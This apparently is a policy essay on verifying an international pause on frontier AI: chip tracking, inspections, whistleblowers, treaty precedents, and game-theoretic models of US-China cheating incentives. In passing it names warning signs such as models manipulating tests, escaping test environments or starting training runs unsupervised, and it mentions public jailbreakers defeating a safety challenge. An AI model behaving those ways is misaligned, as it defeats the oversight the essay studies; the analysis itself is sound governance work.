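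These checks could detect a large training run at a declared site. They would be less reliable at detecting small experiments or one kind of work disguised as another. Most are not ready for use against a government that is trying to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure enough monitoring inside the chips would take two to five years. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on site or switching the chips off.

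This part of the treaty is out of date. In August 2025, it could reasonably focus inspections on training, because existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. METR now thinks AI has helped Anthropic roughly double its pace. Inspectors would therefore have to check how people used permitted models, as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of the treaty's four authors, lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, including software that reads a model's inputs and outputs and flags forbidden research. AI companies already use similar filters to detect other kinds of misuse. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that a filter covered every relevant chip and that nobody was fooling it.

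Scher also suggests checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but would probably want a large data centre to make full use of it. The check would miss the invention but could catch the attempt to scale it up.

### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Chip limits alone can't stop research, so verification also has to include the researchers. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 needed fewer than 8 H100s to develop. A cluster of 8 would be half the size of the smallest one the treaty covers.

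A member that suspected a particular building could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Inspectors would easily recognise a large data centre from the inside, but inspections are of little use unless someone knows which building to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members request short-notice inspections, though none has ever done so.

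The treaty's version is weaker in one important respect, because the council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for this. Agencies can use satellites, intercepted messages and informants without permission, but they may not find enough to convince anyone else.

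Interviews could expose a secret project by revealing inconsistent accounts or unexplained job changes. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already question staff, so the method needs no new technology. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. A small, disciplined team might still avoid detection in interviews.

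Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. The treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that stopped people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US securities regulator gives people who report fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an engineer who reported a secret military project would take a far greater risk than an employee who reports fraud, and the promised protection would come partly from the government the engineer was exposing.

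AI could undermine all the methods that depend on people. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But that cut depends on prison sentences deterring researchers, and a few people willing to take the risk could use AI systems to replace the colleagues who had quit. Once AI can do the research by itself, a violator needs only chips and a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

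### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a slowdown could start without better monitoring technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff and have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computer use.

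AI companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors could examine the jobs using the most computation, check that AI agents were not starting training runs, and limit how long agents worked unsupervised. Choussat and Khoja claim that inspectors could verify detailed restrictions this way "without needing a single new invention".

The claim is fairly convincing for clear prohibitions inside a known company, because a large training run involves many people and leaves many records. Limits on the pace of research would be harder to police, since even METR could only roughly estimate Anthropic's speedup.

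Companies would object that foreign inspectors could steal their methods. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already take them by hacking companies or bribing employees, so inspections would change little. That probably understates the risk, because inspectors would have continuous access to nearly everything, including methods that spies can't reach. Each country would also learn methods it could use if the agreement collapsed, which would make a breakout faster.

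Military work is a bigger obstacle. Neither government would want the other's inspectors reading about its weapons or intelligence projects. The treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which may be the only arrangement armed forces would accept. But this would weaken inspections where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

Inspectors inside known companies would not see undeclared sites. Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' records with the chips at declared sites, then look for discrepancies with satellite images and electricity data. This could reveal that chips were missing, but Nvidia's experience suggests that finding them could take years. Whole-lab inspection could start quickly and would make known companies much harder to misuse, but a lasting halt would also require tracking chips, which is slower.

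### A missile treaty and an ozone treaty

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors can check work logs in China and the United States, since they were able to count nuclear warheads in Russia and the United States. Two useful tests of this comparison are the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

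| | INF Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | November 1981 to December 1987, with a break of over a year | Ozone talks from 1982, with the final round from December 1986 to September 1987 |
| Entry into force | June 1988 | January 1989 |
| What countries counted | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km, and their launchers | Production, imports and exports of listed chemicals |
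| Main checks | Inspections for 13 years, and satellites | Annual reports from each country |
| How cheating came to light | US intelligence on Russian missile tests | Measurements of the air |

Each took six or seven years from the first formal talks to entry into force. START I, a later nuclear treaty with elaborate inspections, was negotiated on and off for nine years and took effect three years after that.

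Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, and monitored the gates of former missile factories. The inspections worked for declared missiles and ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new, undeclared missile that violated the treaty. Intelligence agencies had found the missile, and its tests had reportedly begun about six years before the accusation. Russia denied the violation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

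Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. Their annual reports suggested that they had. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and a year later researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China took action against illegal producers.

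In both cases, outsiders found the violation from physical evidence that was hard to hide, and it took them years. A secret training run leaves less of this evidence. Its chips use electricity and give off heat, but so do those in every other data centre, and no air sample could reveal a new algorithm.

Governments owned the missiles, which had no civilian use, whereas private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business. Unlike a 500-kilometre range limit, a fixed compute limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same 10^24 FLOP. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases, which made those limits easier to accept, but nobody has a comparable substitute for more capable AI.

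The greatest difference between protecting the ozone layer and halting frontier AI may be how much time countries have to act. The ozone layer could recover from several years of illegal emissions. Scher and colleagues think creating a single superintelligence could be irreversible, so countries would have to catch every serious attempt before it succeeded. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that ozone loss was slow enough for countries to agree on research first, in the Vienna Convention of 1985, and on binding limits later. He thinks an AI agreement would have to start with binding limits.

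### How an agreement could end

Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty in force indefinitely. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global supervision.

Finke found that none of the comparable treaties he surveyed specifies what would have to happen for its restrictions to end. Most only explain how an unhappy member can leave. An AI agreement needs to specify the conditions for ending its restrictions, because its members would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could have them.

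A good condition for ending the halt is hard to write. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether resuming is safe. A safety test is more relevant, but companies eager to resume would have a strong incentive to pass it without making their systems safe. Finke describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

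Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose the conditions. If members could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it lapse. This is more realistic than expecting governments to agree on the conditions at the start, but it gives a member that wants to resume a reason to block every proposal.

Finke's example limits only the computation used for training, so AI would keep improving. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a training run at the limit after five years would match one using 243 times as much computation at the start. At Lifland's rate of 6.3-fold a year, it would match one using nearly 10,000 times as much. AI could therefore reach the level the members feared before they debated whether to resume development.

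The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have every reason to refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

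### Lost benefits, concentrated power and the risk of war

The treaty would delay or prevent many useful advances. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep today's AI and that the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine. They chose to keep chips in use for this reason, although destroying them would make a breakout much slower. The exemptions would not make up for any discoveries that more capable general models could have made.

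Scher and colleagues' case for a halt depends on the size of the danger. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from other technologies. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, so most put it lower. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a short slowdown, or none. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they are not confident it would be long enough.

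Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and questioning researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, and propose narrow powers and international oversight. They consider the alternative worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, governments would gain the new surveillance powers long before the treaty prevented that greater concentration of power. The US and Chinese governments would also hold vetoes over rules that bound everyone else.

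The most dangerous provision allows attacks. Scher and colleagues argue that countries already use force against weapons programmes they fear, and cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think writing the rules down would deter violators and make attacks more limited. That may be true when the target is a weaker country. But the council's two founding members both have nuclear weapons, and if one bombed the other's data centres, a promise not to retaliate would offer little protection.

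## Whether the United States and China could agree and keep to a slowdown

A lasting halt would need both the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. By early December, their governments had set up talks about the risks of AI but had not agreed to slow its development.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models seem to be several months behind American ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The UK AI Security Institute put open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability. That figure covers only one kind of ability and leaves out any models that Chinese companies have kept to themselves.

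The gap in chips looks much wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to stress the gap. The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can legally buy, is in Nvidia's second tier.

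A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models if its researchers use their chips well and learn from the leader. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Chinese researchers, who have far less computing power, "incredibly inventive". Smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad also help.

When AI progress speeds up, a company can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. A Chinese company that stayed exactly six months behind Anthropic would have been about 7 points behind on Anthropic's capabilities index at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, and would be about 14 points behind at the pace since then.

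### What the two governments have agreed

| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | AI became a subject for the two countries' strategic talks |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | According to Bessent, agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Miami, mid-December | Planned |

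The two governments gave similar accounts of the Washington summit. Chinese state television's *中美达成八点成果共识* (央视新闻, 2026) lists eight outcomes, including a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

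Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Officials have not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

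In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The report does not mention the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In any case, a rule about who can order an attack would not slow the training of new models.

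Trump has openly opposed limits on AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

Xi sounds more willing to cooperate, but he has not publicly offered to slow Chinese companies. He also risks little by taking this position, because the country that is behind has the most to gain if the country ahead becomes more cautious. If he did agree to a limit, he would have some of the means to enforce it at home. The Carnegie Endowment describes a Chinese system in which developers must already register their models and have them tested.

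### When cheating pays

Suppose that keeping a slowdown agreement is worth 3 to each country. Cheating is worth 5 if nobody detects it and 1 if somebody does, because the other country then goes back to racing. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average:

5(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p*

The expected payoff from cheating is less than 3, the payoff from keeping the deal, only if the chance of detection, *p*, is greater than one half. More generally, if keeping the deal is worth *K*, undetected cheating is worth *U* and detected cheating is worth *D*, then *p* has to exceed (*U* − *K*) / (*U* − *D*) for cheating to be worse than keeping the deal.

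| Case | Keeping the deal | Undetected cheating | Detected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting example | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Safer or more profitable deal | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Cheating could bring a large advantage | 3 | 20 | 1 | 89% |
| Cheating could bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 100 | 1 | 98% |
| Large advantage, with severe punishment | 3 | 20 | −20 | 43% |

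Many people think the advantage could be decisive. An essay in Lawfare describes the possible prize as unassailable military dominance and warns that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. If both governments believed this, inspectors who caught three violations in four would be far too weak to prevent cheating, although they would be good enough in the starting example. Severe punishment would help, but punishing a nuclear power is dangerous.

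Fear that a rival will cheat could also stop a country from signing at all. Suppose a government values a slowdown that both sides keep at 3, an open race at 1, and being left behind by a secret project at −20. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will cheat successfully, the deal is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20, or 0.7, so it would rather race. It would sign only if it put that chance below about 9%.

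Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. How early depends on how quickly a cheater could catch up or pull ahead, which Gan models.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion is fastest when the follower is far behind and has a lot to copy.

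Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead on some scale of ability, and the follower gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. At that speed the follower would cover 30 points in six months, so the leader has a six-month lead. But if the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up, because diffusion supplies only 2 points a month once the gap has halved and almost nothing by the end.

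If *a* is the follower's own research per month, *G* the gap and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

In the example, δ is 4/30 and the catch-up time is about 12 months, twice the original lead.

Gan's main scenario also has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, but Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project and then calculated that they are consistent if diffusion accounts for about 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share for China. If Chinese companies depend more on their own research than this implies, a paused American lead would run out sooner.

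The United States might not need a deal with China to slow down. mtslive, in *America First*, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether that country could slow down by itself. In Gan's main scenario, the leading country could pause for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. That pause would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length would reduce it to 27%.

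A joint pause helps more because it can last longer, and one lasting 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. These percentages depend on very pessimistic assumptions about an unrestrained race, and on the optimistic assumption that the first country to reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) ends the danger from both countries' systems. If the other country's AI remains dangerous after that, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

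### Why an agreement could weaken after 18.9 months

In Gan's model, a joint pause keeps the gap in ability constant, but both countries go on adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has more chips than one that starts early, and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

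Gan combines this with payoffs like those in the example above. Keeping the deal is worth 2.5, undetected cheating 3.2, and detected cheating 1, the same as an open race. The chance of detection therefore has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, for keeping the deal to be worth at least as much as cheating.

Inspectors have to find a violation before the follower catches up, so inspections must become more intensive, and more expensive, as the catch-up time shrinks. The deal is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. At the cost Gan chose, the necessary inspections become too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

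Therefore, 18.9 months is the last point at which both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. It is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost only as illustrations. The table shows how much the date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the deal holds |
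|---|---:|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress, and its own research the rest | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never holds |
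| Leader would have 60% of the control after a race, instead of half | 2.9 |

When rivals are closer in AI capability, each has less time to respond to the other. American export controls may therefore make an agreement easier to keep by limiting China's own research, even though they make it harder to negotiate. Gan finds that slowing the diffusion of advances from the leader to the follower also helps. Halving the rate of diffusion would add 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months. Better security at American companies could therefore help more than further chip controls.

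Shared safety research also extends the agreement by making the pause safer and so more valuable, which weakens the temptation to cheat and leaves more to spend on inspections. The two governments already plan to exchange testing methods, but in the model the follower's safety research is assumed to fully match the leader's, which is a much stronger condition.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, the incentive to comply would disappear more than three years before the pause ended. Cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips could make the incentive last longer. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay constant and the agreement would not weaken in this way. But a freeze on chips would also restrict ordinary uses of AI, so both countries would give up more under the deal.

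Some of Gan's assumptions make the agreement look stronger than it might be. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require inspections about six times as intensive at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times what the deal is worth. In the main example, Gan also holds the leader's opportunity to cheat constant. If growing computing power helped the leader cheat too, and 12 months of secret progress were decisive, the deal would hold only until month 12.4.

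Other assumptions may make it look weaker. Gan treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive, even if the follower's lead is temporary. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches TED-AI first. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

A greater danger does not necessarily make the agreement last longer. When Gan used the main scenario's catastrophe risks, with an 80% chance of disaster in a race, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than restart the race. The follower would therefore not believe the leader's threat to respond, and the deal would work only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less deadly, until month 10.4.

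### Using trade as leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade until China agrees to a mutual deal.

The threat of trade restrictions would work by making refusal worse for China. If China valued a deal at 0.5 and a race at 1, it would refuse the deal. If refusing also meant losing trade that it valued at 1, racing would be worth 0 and China would sign. After China signed, the threat would discourage cheating only if the United States could still detect violations and was willing to restrict trade in response.

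The strongest objection is that restrictions encourage China to do without American goods. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent himself said China had ordered few H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, which supports this view.

A supporter of trade leverage could reply that China would find American customers harder to replace than chips, and that even catching up in chips would take years. If superhuman AI is only a year or two away, three years of leverage would be enough. But restrictions give China a reason to agree only if it could escape them by slowing down. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent's account of the talks did not link those controls to a slowdown.

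The threat would also conflict with Trump's trade policy. The two governments have been negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, and analysts told CNA that the new chip controls could already test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

### Agreeing on warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a pact could work without trust. In the Fortune essay *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments should negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They disagree about surveillance, censorship and military power, but neither would benefit from losing control of AI.

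The two countries would agree in advance on signs that a dangerous ability was close. Wagman suggests watching for AI doing much more of its own research, attempts by models to manipulate tests, rapid progress towards biological or cyber weapons, and unusual growth in computing power. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. The pact would need enough detection and punishment to deter cheating, but not perfect inspections.

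The two governments may disagree about whether a sign has appeared. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster research had become. Chinese officials would have far less access to American companies, and each government would want to interpret the signs more strictly for its rival than for itself. Some signs may also have appeared already, so a pact signed now could require an immediate slowdown, which the two governments have been unwilling to accept.

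Wagman's approach is more convincing if the pact relies on signs that are easy to recognise, such as a model escaping from its test environment or beating a particular cyber range. Governments could also agree to respond to any one of several signs, so that a dispute about one would not block a response. They could start from the incident channel and the dialogue on testing. But easily recognised signs may come late, as GPT-6 Astra's sudden success on the UK's hardest cyber range showed.

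### The case that neither leader will agree

Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) doubts that the two leaders will slow AI down but does not rule it out. Events since September give more reason for doubt than for optimism. Trump says he wants to preserve the American lead, and Bessent calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China also has reason to refuse a freeze, which would leave it behind.

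The best argument against this pessimism is that political positions can change quickly. In May the two countries had no formal AI dialogue, but by September they had agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Choussat and Khoja believe inspectors could start work as soon as politicians wanted them to. A serious accident could change politicians' minds, especially if it harmed both countries.

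Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would slow either country's progress in AI, so their willingness to talk is weak evidence that they would accept a real limit. An accident might persuade them, but it could also come too late, or lead each to blame the other. On current evidence, a binding slowdown between the two countries before the end of 2027 looks unlikely. A narrower agreement on incidents and testing is much more plausible.

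### Third countries and openly released models

A deal between two countries would leave all others free to continue. Few other countries could build a frontier model soon, but they could catch up if the leaders stopped for long enough. In the earlier example, a third country that was 60 points behind and did half as much research of its own would reach the paused leader in about 21 months, if methods spread to it at the same rate. The two governments could therefore ignore such countries if they planned a short pause, but not if they planned one of five years.

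Third countries could also host forbidden work. The new American chip controls cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, which suggests that American officials already see this as a gap. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. If China joined a slowdown, it could press those partners to follow the same rules, but they would also give it more places to hide a project if it wanted to cheat.

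The two governments would have considerable power over other countries if they acted together. They could refuse to sell chips to any country that stayed outside the agreement, as the draft treaty proposes, though they would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands. A country without new chips could still improve its algorithms, but it would struggle to test them at scale.

Openly released models are harder to control because nobody can recall the copies. A company or government that downloaded a capable model before the agreement could keep training it on a small number of chips, and inspectors who counted large training runs might never notice.

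Open releases during a slowdown would also speed up diffusion. In the earlier example, doubling the rate of diffusion would cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. If American companies released their best models openly, China would have less to discover for itself. If Chinese companies did so, countries outside the agreement would benefit.

An agreement would probably need to forbid open releases of models above some level of ability. This would affect China more than the United States, because open models are a larger part of China's AI industry and their makers use them to win customers abroad. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to better chips for approved uses. Outside researchers would also lose models they can inspect without a company's permission, including those that now help each country judge the other's progress.

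The ban would have to start at about the same time as the pause. If frontier development stopped in January 2027 but open development continued at its recent pace, open models would close their four-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability between May and August. Anyone with enough chips to run them would then have the abilities that had persuaded the two governments to stop.
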